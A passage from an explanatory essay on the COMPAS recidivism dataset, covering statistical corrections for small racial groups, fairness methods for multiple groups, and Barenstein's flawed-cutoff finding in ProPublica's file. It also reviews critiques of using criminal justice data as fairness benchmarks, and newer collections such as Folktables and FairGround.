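A tool with the same 32.3 percent false positive rate for all six groups would still show a spread of about 8 points in data with Broward's group sizes. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract an estimate of the last term, as in the bottom row of the table. For COMPAS, this lowers the spread only from 13.7 to 11.4 points.

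The correction removes the bias but not the noise. The eight Native American defendants account for 86 percent of the amount subtracted, and one more false positive among them would raise the corrected spread from 11.4 to 14.7 points. The formula also fails when a small group's observed rate is 0 or 100 percent, as in Mickel's table, because it then estimates the sampling variance as zero, as if the rate were known exactly.

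Confidence intervals need a further correction. Analysts often calculate them with the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the data many times and recalculates the measure. Each redraw adds sampling noise to the noise already in the data. Lum and colleagues subtract both layers by replacing the sampling variance Y(1 − Y)/n with 2Y(1 − Y)/n − Y(1 − Y)/n², calculated from the redrawn rates. They tested this in simulations where a model performed equally well for 100 groups of 50 people. The usual 95 percent interval and the interval with a single correction did not contain the true variance, zero, in any of the 1,000 runs. The interval with both corrections contained it in 99.7 percent of runs.

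On the Adult income data, the usual method found clear racial differences in the true positive rate, but the double-corrected interval included zero. American Indians and Eskimos made up 0.9 percent of that test set. Lum and colleagues object to the common practice of dropping such small groups to get stable numbers, because it excludes already marginalised people from the analysis. They keep the groups and report the uncertainty.

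### Borrowing information from larger groups

Hierarchical models, which statisticians also call random-effects models, offer a compromise between separate rates and a merged one. Lum and colleagues point to them as a well-studied alternative. In the simplest version, the estimate for a group is a weighted average of its own rate and the average across groups:

estimate_k = w_k × Y_k + (1 − w_k) × Ȳ, where w_k = τ² / (τ² + σ_k²)

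Here τ² is the true variance between groups, for which the corrected variance can serve as an estimate. A large group has a small σ_k², so its weight is close to 1 and it keeps its own rate. A small group moves towards the average. Applied to the Broward false positive rates, with Ȳ at 25.1 percent, the formula gives:

| Group | People with no new arrest | Own rate | Weight on own rate | Pooled estimate |
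|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1,795 | 44.8% | 0.99 | 44.6% |
| Hispanic | 405 | 21.5% | 0.97 | 21.6% |
| Asian | 23 | 8.7% | 0.79 | 12.1% |
| Native American | 8 | 37.5% | 0.31 | 28.9% |

Merging is the extreme case in which every weight within the merged group is zero. A "Not Caucasian" category therefore discards a precise rate for Black defendants and a fairly precise one for Hispanic defendants, although only the rates for the two tiny groups were imprecise enough to need pooling.

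About 70 percent of the pooled estimate for Native American defendants comes from the other groups, on the assumption that Native American defendants resemble them. If the tool treats Native American defendants much worse, the estimate will understate the difference. A pooled estimate is a sensible best guess for a small group, but it would be a mistake to cite it as evidence that the group is treated fairly.

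### Training models for more than two groups

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a standard called multicalibration, which strengthens the calibration that Northpointe's defenders care about. The researcher lists a collection of groups, which may overlap and may combine several traits, such as Hispanic men under 25. For every group S in the collection and every predicted risk v, the following must hold, apart from a small share of people:

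|v − average true risk of the members of S with prediction v| ≤ α

Calibration for a merged group is much weaker than calibration for each group within it. A score could underestimate the risk of Black defendants, overestimate that of Hispanic defendants, and still be calibrated for "Not Caucasian" people as a whole. Multicalibration rules this out if both groups are on the list of groups to be calibrated. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that their algorithm, which corrects the predictions in repeated small steps, can adjust any existing predictor without making it less accurate.

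Multicalibration's guarantee covers only groups that make up at least a minimum share of the population, γ. The simplest upper bound on the data needed grows with 1/γ⁶, so halving γ multiplies the bound by 64. Tighter bounds exist, but no algorithm can check calibration across ten deciles with 11 people, about one per decile. A researcher who set γ at 5 percent would protect the Hispanic and Other categories but leave out Asian and Native American defendants, which is still far better than filtering the data to two groups. Multicalibration also addresses only the bias that an algorithm adds when it learns from data. If the arrest records are biased, a multicalibrated score will reproduce that bias accurately for every group.

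Subgroup fairness, a definition by Michael Kearns and colleagues, also covers many overlapping groups, but it multiplies each group's disparity by the group's size. For false positives the quantity is:

(share of all people who are in the group and had no new arrest) × |group's rate − overall rate|

For Black defendants in Broward, this comes to 0.031. If COMPAS had rated all eight Native American defendants with no new arrest higher risk, the figure for their group would be 0.00075, about a fortieth as large. Kobayashi and Nakao object that weighting by size leads auditors to ignore discrimination against small minorities. The weighting also prevents false alarms from noise, so their objection is about what auditors should do when they cannot tell noise from discrimination.

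Their own method, one-vs.-one mitigation, extends methods built for two groups:

1. Split the data into every possible pair of groups.
2. Apply an existing two-group method to each pair.
3. Give each person a vote, favourable or unfavourable, from every pair that includes their group.
4. Combine the share of favourable votes V with the average predicted probability R in a score, T = wV + (1 − w)R, where w is the number of groups minus one, divided by the number of groups.
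5. Choose a cutoff on T for each group that gives the best accuracy while keeping the largest deviation from the overall rate below a limit.

With four groups, w is 0.75. A person with two favourable votes out of three and an average probability of 0.6 gets 0.75 × 0.67 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.65. Kobayashi and Nakao tested the method on COMPAS with four groups defined by race and sex. In every setting, disparities were lower than with the ordinary two-group methods, and accuracy did not fall significantly. On the Adult data, accuracy under equalised odds fell from at least 0.77 to 0.74.

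Kobayashi and Nakao still merged race into white and non-white, so their smallest COMPAS group had 480 people. With all six race categories, five of the 15 pairs would include the 11 Native American defendants, about nine of whom would be in the training data. The share of those nine with a favourable prediction can change only in steps of 11 percentage points, so there may be no cutoff that brings it within the 3-point limit they used. The separate cutoffs also raise the same constitutional problem as any other race-specific threshold.

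FAIM has a similar problem because it needs each group's distribution of scores. It can handle six groups in principle, but 11 scores are too few to estimate a distribution well.

### Is race an attribute at all?

All of these methods treat race as a value attached to a person. Hanna and colleagues argue that this is the underlying mistake and that better categories won't correct it. They see race as a relation between groups that institutions create and maintain. Group fairness measures treat the groups as interchangeable, so a 10-point gap counts the same whichever group it disadvantages. They also point to scholars who reject comparisons between people who are identical except for race. ProPublica's regression, for example, compares a white man with a Black man who has the same number of prior offences, but if police stop Black men more often, the number of priors is partly an effect of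 race.

Race has several measurable dimensions. Hanna and colleagues distinguish how people identify themselves, how others see them, how they think others see them, and physical features such as skin colour. Self-identification may suit a study of voting, and race as others see it may suit a study of discrimination. This partly justifies the Broward column. If officers filled it in by sight, it records the race they saw, which is the relevant one for studying how police treated people.

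*Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2018) describes a dilemma. A system that ignores race will reproduce racial inequality, and nobody will be able to measure it. But using racial categories, even to correct unfairness, reinforces categories that exist to mark some people as inferior.

Benthall and Haynes propose a way out. An algorithm would look for groups that are actually segregated, in neighbourhoods or social networks, using data on appearance, class and ancestry but no racial labels. Fairness methods would then equalise outcomes across those groups. Their starting point is a standard index of segregation between two groups:

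D = ½ Σ |w_i / W − b_i / B|

Here w_i and b_i are the numbers of white and Black residents in area i, and W and B are the totals. D is 0 when both groups are spread across the areas in the same proportions and 1 when they share no area. Benthall and Haynes would replace the racial labels in D with traits that an algorithm finds to be segregated.

Hanna and colleagues share much of the diagnosis but reject this remedy. They argue that race has real effects in the world, so replacing it with something that resembles it fails to address the problem. They add that residential segregation may be the wrong guide to inequality in criminal justice, and that people will read the new groups as races anyway. Nobody could test the proposal on the COMPAS dataset, because it has no information on where defendants lived.

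The COMPAS case is the best reply to the deeper objection. Northpointe left race out of the tool, and the scores still differed by race. ProPublica could show this only because the sheriff's office had recorded race, in crude categories and by an unknown method. Hanna and colleagues accept that researchers must measure race to find such patterns, and they support reporting results separately for each group. Their objection is a stronger argument against stopping at the six categories than against using them.

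They recommend that researchers also study what produced the data, and they cite a survey by Rashida Richardson and colleagues of 13 jurisdictions with predictive policing systems. In nine of them, the systems used data from periods when the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. A similar inquiry into Broward's arrests would address how far the arrest gap reflects policing, which no choice of categories can show.

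### Writing the choice down

Benthall and Haynes recommend recording who assigned each racial label in a dataset, when and under what circumstances. Hanna and colleagues ask researchers to state their categories, measurements and motives, and to collect more than one measure of race where possible. Mickel turned such advice into CIRCSheets, a questionnaire for developers of datasets or models. Its questions cover which categories they used and why, who decided each person's race, whether a person could have more than one, which groups the categories hide, and what the developers know about the cultural setting.

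Mickel filled in a sheet for COMPAS, but many of the answers are unknown. Mickel also warns that the data can't reveal bias against Middle Eastern and North African people, whom staff most likely recorded as Caucasian.

Mickel discussed the questions with academics in Black studies, Latinx studies and sociology, but did not test whether the sheets change what researchers do. Mickel also warns that the sheets will help less if people treat them as one more checklist. The COMPAS example leaves a gap, because Mickel answered "not applicable" to the question of how a model implements the racial categories, on the grounds that the sheet describes a dataset. Toolkits reduce six categories to two at that stage, so each loader would need its own answer. For AIF360's `load_preproc_data_compas`, the answer could be one sentence saying that it deletes all 894 Hispanic, Asian, Native American and Other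 defendants.

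## Can results on the COMPAS dataset be trusted as evidence about fairness methods?

A good result on the COMPAS dataset is weak evidence that a method would make decisions about defendants fairer, partly because the column most models learn to predict, two-year recidivism, contains a mistake.

### The missing cutoff

ProPublica had criminal records up to 1 April 2016, so it could follow people for two full years only if Broward County had scored them by 1 April 2014. Barenstein found that ProPublica applied this limit to people without a new arrest but not to people with one. For example, ProPublica included people scored in September 2014 and arrested again that November, but left out people scored the same month who were not arrested again. This added 998 people to the file, all with a new arrest. Without them, the file has 6,216 people instead of 7,214, and the recidivism rate is 36.2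 percent instead of 45.1.

Two checks support the lower figure. An even earlier cutoff, in mid-January 2014, gives 36.3 percent. A survival analysis of the larger group of 10,331 people, which accounts for their different follow-up periods, gives 34 percent. Northpointe reanalysed ProPublica's data in 2016 to rebut its story, as did Flores and colleagues, but neither group noticed the problem.

In this table, the first figure in each pair comes from ProPublica's file and the second from Barenstein's corrected version:

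| | All defendants | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 7,214 → 6,216 | 3,696 → 3,139 | 2,454 → 2,132 |
| Base rate | 45% → 36% | 51% → 43% | 39% → 30% |
| False positive rate | 32.3% → 32.3% | 44.8% → 44.8% | 23.5% → 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 37.4% → 37.3% | 28.0% → 27.9% | 47.7% → 48.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 61% → 52% | 63% → 55% | 59% → 49% |
| Accuracy | 65.4% → 65.8% | 63.8% → 62.4% | 67.0% → 68.9% |

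The correction removes only people with a new arrest, so it cannot change the false positive rate, which is calculated from people without one. The false negative rate barely changes because COMPAS rated 62 percent of the 998 removed people higher risk, compared with 63 percent of the others with a new arrest. ProPublica's main finding therefore holds. The two definitions of fairness also still conflict mathematically, because the base rates still differ.

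Northpointe's argument is more open to criticism. A higher-risk rating was right for 52 percent of the people who got it, and for white defendants it was wrong slightly more often than right. The gap in predictive value between Black and white defendants grows from about 4 percentage points to 6, so predictive parity holds less well than it seemed in 2016.

The correction also removes most of COMPAS's advantage over a rule that predicts no new arrest for anyone. In ProPublica's file, that rule is right for 54.9 percent of people, about 10 points worse than COMPAS. In the corrected file it is right for 63.8 percent, 2 points worse than COMPAS, and for white defendants it is slightly better (69.8 percent against 68.9). The comparison uses ProPublica's cutoff of 5, and a stricter one might make COMPAS more accurate. The score ranks people equally well in both files, and Barenstein's two ROC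 curves lie on top of each other. But many papers on fairness methods report accuracy, and an accuracy of 66 percent is much less impressive when the simple rule gets 64 percent than when it gets 55.

An audit of the tool's error rates can therefore use the flawed file fairly safely, but a new model trained on the file will overestimate risk, because the extra people multiply the odds of a new arrest by 3,251 / 2,253, or 1.44. Suppose the model rates people higher risk when it puts their chance of a new arrest above 50 percent. If the 998 extra people have records as well as scores like those of the others who were arrested again, the model will flag people whose actual chance is as low as about 41 percent. Testing it on other rows of the same file would not reveal the problem, because those rows have the same surplus.

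Smaller faults remain after the correction. ProPublica calculated ages as of April 2016, but the county had scored these people in 2013 and 2014, so the ages in the file are between one and three years too high. Age is one of the strongest predictors of a new arrest. ProPublica also left out the 756 people with the highest ID numbers, and Barenstein could find no reason for this.

### Arrests, offences and people in custody

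Even a perfect two-year label would record arrests, not offences, and the difference affects what a fairness method does.

Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 people, 50 reoffend, and a perfect tool flags exactly those 50. Police arrest 40 of the reoffenders in group A and 30 of those in group B. In the data, 60 members of group A have no new arrest, and the tool has flagged 10 of them, so its false positive rate appears to be 17 percent. In group B it has flagged 20 of 70, or 29 percent. The tool therefore appears biased against group B, and a method that equalises the two rates would have to introduce real mistakes to close the gap. Bao and colleagues cite research by Wang and others, who conclude more generally that when label errors differ between groups, enforcing fairness on the recorded labels can make both accuracy and fairness worse on the true labels.

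Researchers can test how much a result changes under different assumed amounts of label error. This is worth doing, but nobody knows which amount is right for Broward. Some psychology researchers add people's own reports of reoffending, which ProPublica's file does not have. Even violent arrests may be an unreliable label, despite the evidence that they match victims' reports. Bao and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Fogliato and others in which violent arrest rates still varied with features of the offence, including race.

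The label also measures the wrong outcome for pretrial decisions, the setting it comes from. In American law, preventing flight and preventing violent crime are among the few concerns that justify detention before trial. Two-year recidivism counts any new misdemeanour or felony that led to a jail booking, even after the original case has closed. A model could predict this label very well and still be of little use to a judge deciding whether to release someone.

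The file also lacks outcomes for some people, because researchers can see whether a person would be arrested again only if the person is free. ProPublica therefore required two years outside custody for people with no new arrest, but not for people with one. Barenstein estimates that this requirement excluded roughly one in ten of the people the county scored in 2013. If judges detained Black defendants for longer than white defendants with similar records, the rule removed more of the Black defendants who had no new arrest, and the measured base rates differ by more than they should.

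The scores may also have influenced the outcomes. Barenstein cites a study of the same Broward data by Bo Cowgill, who found a noticeable effect at the boundaries between score categories. Cowgill points out that judges sometimes use the scores in bail decisions and that time in jail affects whether people reoffend. If a score of 5 leads to more time in jail than a score of 4, part of the difference in later arrests between people with those scores results from the rating that researchers are trying to evaluate.

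### The same data, prepared differently

Researchers who agree on the label can still reach different conclusions if they prepare the data differently. In a 2019 comparison of fairness methods, Friedler and colleagues found that the methods' results were sensitive both to how they encoded the data and to how they happened to divide it into training and test rows.

Simson and colleagues, who had counted how papers recode race in COMPAS, measured the effect of preparation on another popular dataset, Bank Marketing. It describes phone calls in which a Portuguese bank tried to sell long-term deposits, and the task is to predict whether the client signed up. The experiment went as follows:

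1. They took nine papers that used the dataset and recorded three choices: which version of the file each used, which attribute it treated as protected, and how it divided people into groups. The nine papers had made seven different combinations of choices.
2. They prepared the data in all seven ways and trained 13 models on each version, a logistic regression and 12 standard configurations from an automated machine learning library. They averaged the results over ten random splits into training and test rows.
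3. Within each version they ranked the 13 models by F1 score, a measure of predictive performance, and again by equalised odds.
4. They compared the rankings between versions using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated.

Across versions of the dataset prepared as in different papers, model rankings by F1 score had an average correlation of 0.747, compared with 0.04 for rankings by equalised odds. A researcher looking for the most accurate model would therefore have chosen similarly whichever paper's preparation they copied, but one looking for the fairest would have been close to choosing at random. The second-fairest model in one version was the second-least fair in another.

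The experiment concerns age, job and marital status, not race, so it is indirect evidence about COMPAS. Part of the disagreement behind the 0.04 arises because the seven versions protect different attributes, and there is no reason to expect the model that is fairest between age groups to be fairest between married and unmarried clients. Simson and colleagues also use a version of equalised odds that compares only true positive rates, which leaves out the false positive rates on which ProPublica based its story. They note that true positive rates are noisy here because they depend only on the clients who signed up.

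Rankings by disparate impact, the ratio between the groups' shares of favourable predictions, are only slightly steadier. Simson and colleagues reran the experiment with the methods from Friedler and colleagues' comparison, most of them designed to improve fairness. Across different ways of preparing the data, the correlations between rankings of the methods were 0.81 to 0.97 for accuracy and −0.13 to 0.76 for disparate impact, with an average of about 0.25 for the latter. On both fairness measures, then, data preparation affects conclusions about fairness more than conclusions about accuracy. There is no reason to expect more stability on COMPAS, where regrouping the same scores moves the gap in false positive rates between 14 and 23 points.

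Chance also affects results on fairness benchmarks. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2024), Cooper and colleagues studied how much predictions vary when researchers train the same kind of model on different samples of the same data. For some people, the predictions varied so much that they were effectively arbitrary. They concluded that, after accounting for this, predictions on most benchmarks in the field were already close to fair without a fairness method.

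The Broward file is also small enough that results can depend on which people happen to be in the test set. A test set made from one fifth of the 7,214 people contains about 360 Black and 300 white defendants with no new arrest. The COMPAS score's false positive rates for the two groups differ by 21 points in the whole file, but in a random fifth of it the gap would usually fall between 15 and 28. Cutting the gap from 21 points to 16 on a single split is therefore weak evidence that a method works. Comparing two methods on the same test rows reduces the problem, since both are subject to the same luck, and repeating the experiment over many splits reduces it further. The problem is most serious when readers compare numbers from different papers, as a benchmark is supposed to let them do.

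*Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment that points the same way. It introduced FairGround, a collection of 44 datasets, and paired each dataset with its available protected attributes to give 136 test cases. Seven fairness methods and an uncorrected logistic regression were run five times on every case, for a total of 5,440 models. In many cases the methods changed a measure by no more than 0.01. Three of the seven tended to rank well, but their positions varied a great deal from case to case, and no method was consistently best. The most important factor was how easily a model could predict the protected attribute from the other columns, which is a property of the dataset rather than the method.

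The FairGround results also show that testing only on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, the three most common datasets, can hide a method's strengths. The subgroup fairness method of Kearns and colleagues and a method that adjusts a finished model's predictions each performed best on at least one dataset in the full collection, but never on those three. Someone who developed either method and followed the usual practice of testing on those three might reasonably have given up on it.

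### The call to stop

Bao and colleagues, who included specialists in risk assessment, argued in 2021 that researchers should stop using COMPAS, and criminal justice data in general, as generic examples for testing new fairness methods. Their main objections were that the data contains errors, so a method that does well on its labels may not do well in reality, and that using the data outside its setting makes it easy to mistake the result for a finding about criminal justice.

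The second objection rests partly on papers that mistake which outcome is good for the defendant. Some treat a high-risk rating as the outcome a defendant would want, because "high risk" is the positive label in the dataset. One of Bao's co-authors had seen this several times when reviewing for leading conferences. Other papers count being granted bail as favourable, although many defendants cannot pay it and stay in jail. A researcher who knew how the courts work would not make either mistake, and a method that equalises access to the wrong outcome does harm if anyone adopts it.

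Bao and colleagues blame the way the field publishes:

- Most papers propose a method and have to show that it beats earlier ones. The dataset is only the place where the contest happens, and reviewers check claims about the method far more carefully than claims about criminal justice.
- Conferences work to short deadlines. Reviewers may ask for results on another dataset, and the authors have less than a week to answer, so they take whatever is free, involves people and has demographic labels. COMPAS meets all of these conditions and comes with a famous news story.
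- Once an influential paper has used a dataset, later papers repeat the experiment for comparison. Leaving it out risks rejection, so even researchers who know about the flaws have a reason to include it.

This is a convincing account of why the criticism has had little effect. An individual researcher who drops COMPAS bears the disadvantages, while the field gets the benefit. Bao and colleagues therefore direct some of their advice at reviewers, who could ask for well-designed simulations instead. In a simulation, unlike in arrest records, the researcher knows who really reoffended and can check whether a method helps when the recorded label is wrong.

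They criticize papers that use the data to promote a method, but they accept studies of the data itself and do not ask for a complete ban. They encourage researchers to document risk assessment datasets, identify the assumptions behind fairness algorithms, and test whether an algorithm still works when those assumptions are slightly wrong. They also want computer scientists to work with criminologists, but admit that the timetables are hard to reconcile, since getting access to other criminal justice data often means applying months ahead.

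### The case for keeping it

A defender of the benchmark can reply that much of this criticism doesn't apply to what a methods paper claims. If a paper claims that an algorithm equalises two error rates and loses less accuracy than its rivals, that can be tested on a given table even if police bias affected the labels. The flaws of the COMPAS dataset are also unusually well documented, whereas a less familiar dataset may have flaws that nobody has looked for.

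This defence works for the narrow claim, but it removes most of the dataset's appeal. If it doesn't matter how the labels relate to real crime, it also doesn't matter that the data came from a real court, and a simulated table would do as well.

COMPAS is also a poor dataset for ranking methods by accuracy. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) reports the accuracy of four ordinary models on 2,112 Black and white defendants from the file. Logistic regression got 67.05 percent, a small decision tree 67.00, gradient boosting 66.48 and a random forest 66.34. These figures span only 0.7 points, while the margin of error on each is about 2 points. The more powerful models did no better than logistic regression, presumably because age and a few counts of past offences contain only so much information. The models differed more in their demographic parity gap, the difference between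 the shares of Black and white defendants predicted to be rearrested, which ranged from 22 to 26 points. A new method may therefore look good on COMPAS simply because accuracy has little room to fall.

Keeping the dataset makes most sense for studying COMPAS in Broward County, which is what it was built for. ProPublica's audit, the replies to it, and later studies of how the score treats Hispanic defendants or young men all use it for this purpose.

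### COMPAS in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still regularly use the dataset five years after Bao and colleagues' appeal. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found it in 30 of the studies it reviewed, behind Adult with 48 and German Credit with 37. It is a standard choice for software engineers developing ways to reduce bias, such as the method in *FairRF* (2026).

Some fairness papers use COMPAS without addressing the criticism of the dataset. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) uses five datasets, including COMPAS, through IBM's AIF360 and states that they "do not require additional pre-processing or cleaning". But AIF360's COMPAS loaders preprocess the data, each differently, before a researcher sees it.

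Barenstein's correction has not become standard either. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, from October 2026, keeps 5,278 Black and white defendants, about 47 percent of whom have a new arrest. In Barenstein's corrected file, the figure for those two groups together is about 38 percent. The paper describes its filters openly, so readers can tell that it still includes the extra people the correction removes.

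The dataset has also become a test for language models. Researchers write out each defendant's row as text and ask a model to predict whether the person will reoffend. The studies differ in what they do with race:

| Study | Use of the dataset |
|---|---|
| *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) | Tests whether a model trained to reward fair reasoning on another benchmark also helps here. Compares African American and white defendants. |
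| *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) | Adjusts language models' predictions to reduce group gaps. Compares African American and white defendants, and removes race and sex from the text. |
| *SMITE* (2025) | Chooses the examples shown to a model before it answers. Uses 5,278 people but mainly compares men and women. |
| *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) | Includes recidivism prediction among its tasks for code that language models write. Treats age, sex and race as protected, and starts from 11,001 people. |

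*SMITE* cites Bao and colleagues as the source of the dataset, although they ask researchers not to use it in this way. The dataset includes only Black and white defendants, 5,278 in all, a filter that serves no purpose in a comparison of men and women. The study of generated code uses yet another version of the data, with 11,001 people. That number equals ProPublica's 11,757 pretrial defendants minus the 756 it left out without explanation, so the researchers probably started from a file that ProPublica had already cut.

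*Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* presents COMPAS as one of three "real-world decision-making settings" and notes that courts increasingly use machine learning. This is close to the reading Bao and colleagues warned against. The experiment can show that the technique narrows a gap on Broward's arrest records, but those records have the faults already described, and courts do not make bail decisions by prompting a language model with a row from a table.

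Language models' results on COMPAS may also partly reflect recall. ProPublica's file, which includes names and outcomes, has been on the public web since 2016, and a large literature describes its patterns. A language model may have been trained on some of this material. A logistic regression trained from scratch cannot have this advantage, which makes the two harder to compare on COMPAS.

### What newer collections do about race

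The best-known replacement for the older datasets is Folktables, which Frances Ding and colleagues introduced in *Retiring Adult* (2021). It uses American Community Survey data for five prediction tasks, about income, employment, public health coverage, moving house and travel time to work. Researchers adopted it quickly, but in the 2023 papers that Simson and colleagues checked, it appeared more often alongside Adult and COMPAS than in place of them.

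Folktables largely solves the problem of small numbers. Its income task has 1,664,500 people, so a group with the same share as Native Americans in ProPublica's trimmed file, 0.2 percent, would have about 3,000 members instead of 11. The survey also follows the 1997 federal standard, so its respondents, unlike the Broward defendants, can have more than one race on record. Researchers use more categories when the data allow it. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, for example, uses the same method to compare five racial groups on Folktables' income task and the conventional two on COMPAS. The use of two groups on COMPAS is therefore not always due to a limit of the method.

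FairGround is more ambitious and tries to standardise how researchers load and prepare data from many sources. Its software documents each step and lets users change it. For race, they can keep the original categories or group them into a majority and a minority. Grouping is the default when users request binary data, and if there are several protected attributes, the software then combines them into a single yes-or-no value for each person.

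Simson and colleagues used this binary form for all 5,440 models because some of the methods they compared accept only two groups. Three of the five researchers had earlier criticised the field for reducing protected attributes to two groups, so their own experiment shows how strong the technical pressure to do so is. Readers of the FairGround code, however, can see the reduction and turn it off. The default setting still merges groups, and for a file like Broward's it is not obvious which group counts as the majority. If "majority" means the largest group, Black defendants would be the majority and white defendants would be merged into the minority with everyone else.

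The FairGround collection keeps COMPAS, in three versions with 6,172, 4,743 and 11,757 people. The first is the same size as ProPublica's trimmed file, so it presumably still contains Barenstein's error. FairGround also proposes a smaller set of 22 test cases, chosen so that fairness methods behave as differently as possible on them. All three versions of COMPAS are in that set, but none has race as the protected attribute. The selection procedure picked age for two of them and the combination of sex and age for the third. Race is the protected attribute in most of the Folktables cases in the set.

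Neither Folktables nor FairGround is a good substitute for COMPAS in studying race in criminal justice. Folktables has no data on arrests or court decisions. FairGround includes New York police stops and a Chicago list that scored people for their risk of involvement in shootings, but both datasets come from policing, so they raise the same doubts as COMPAS about what the records measure.
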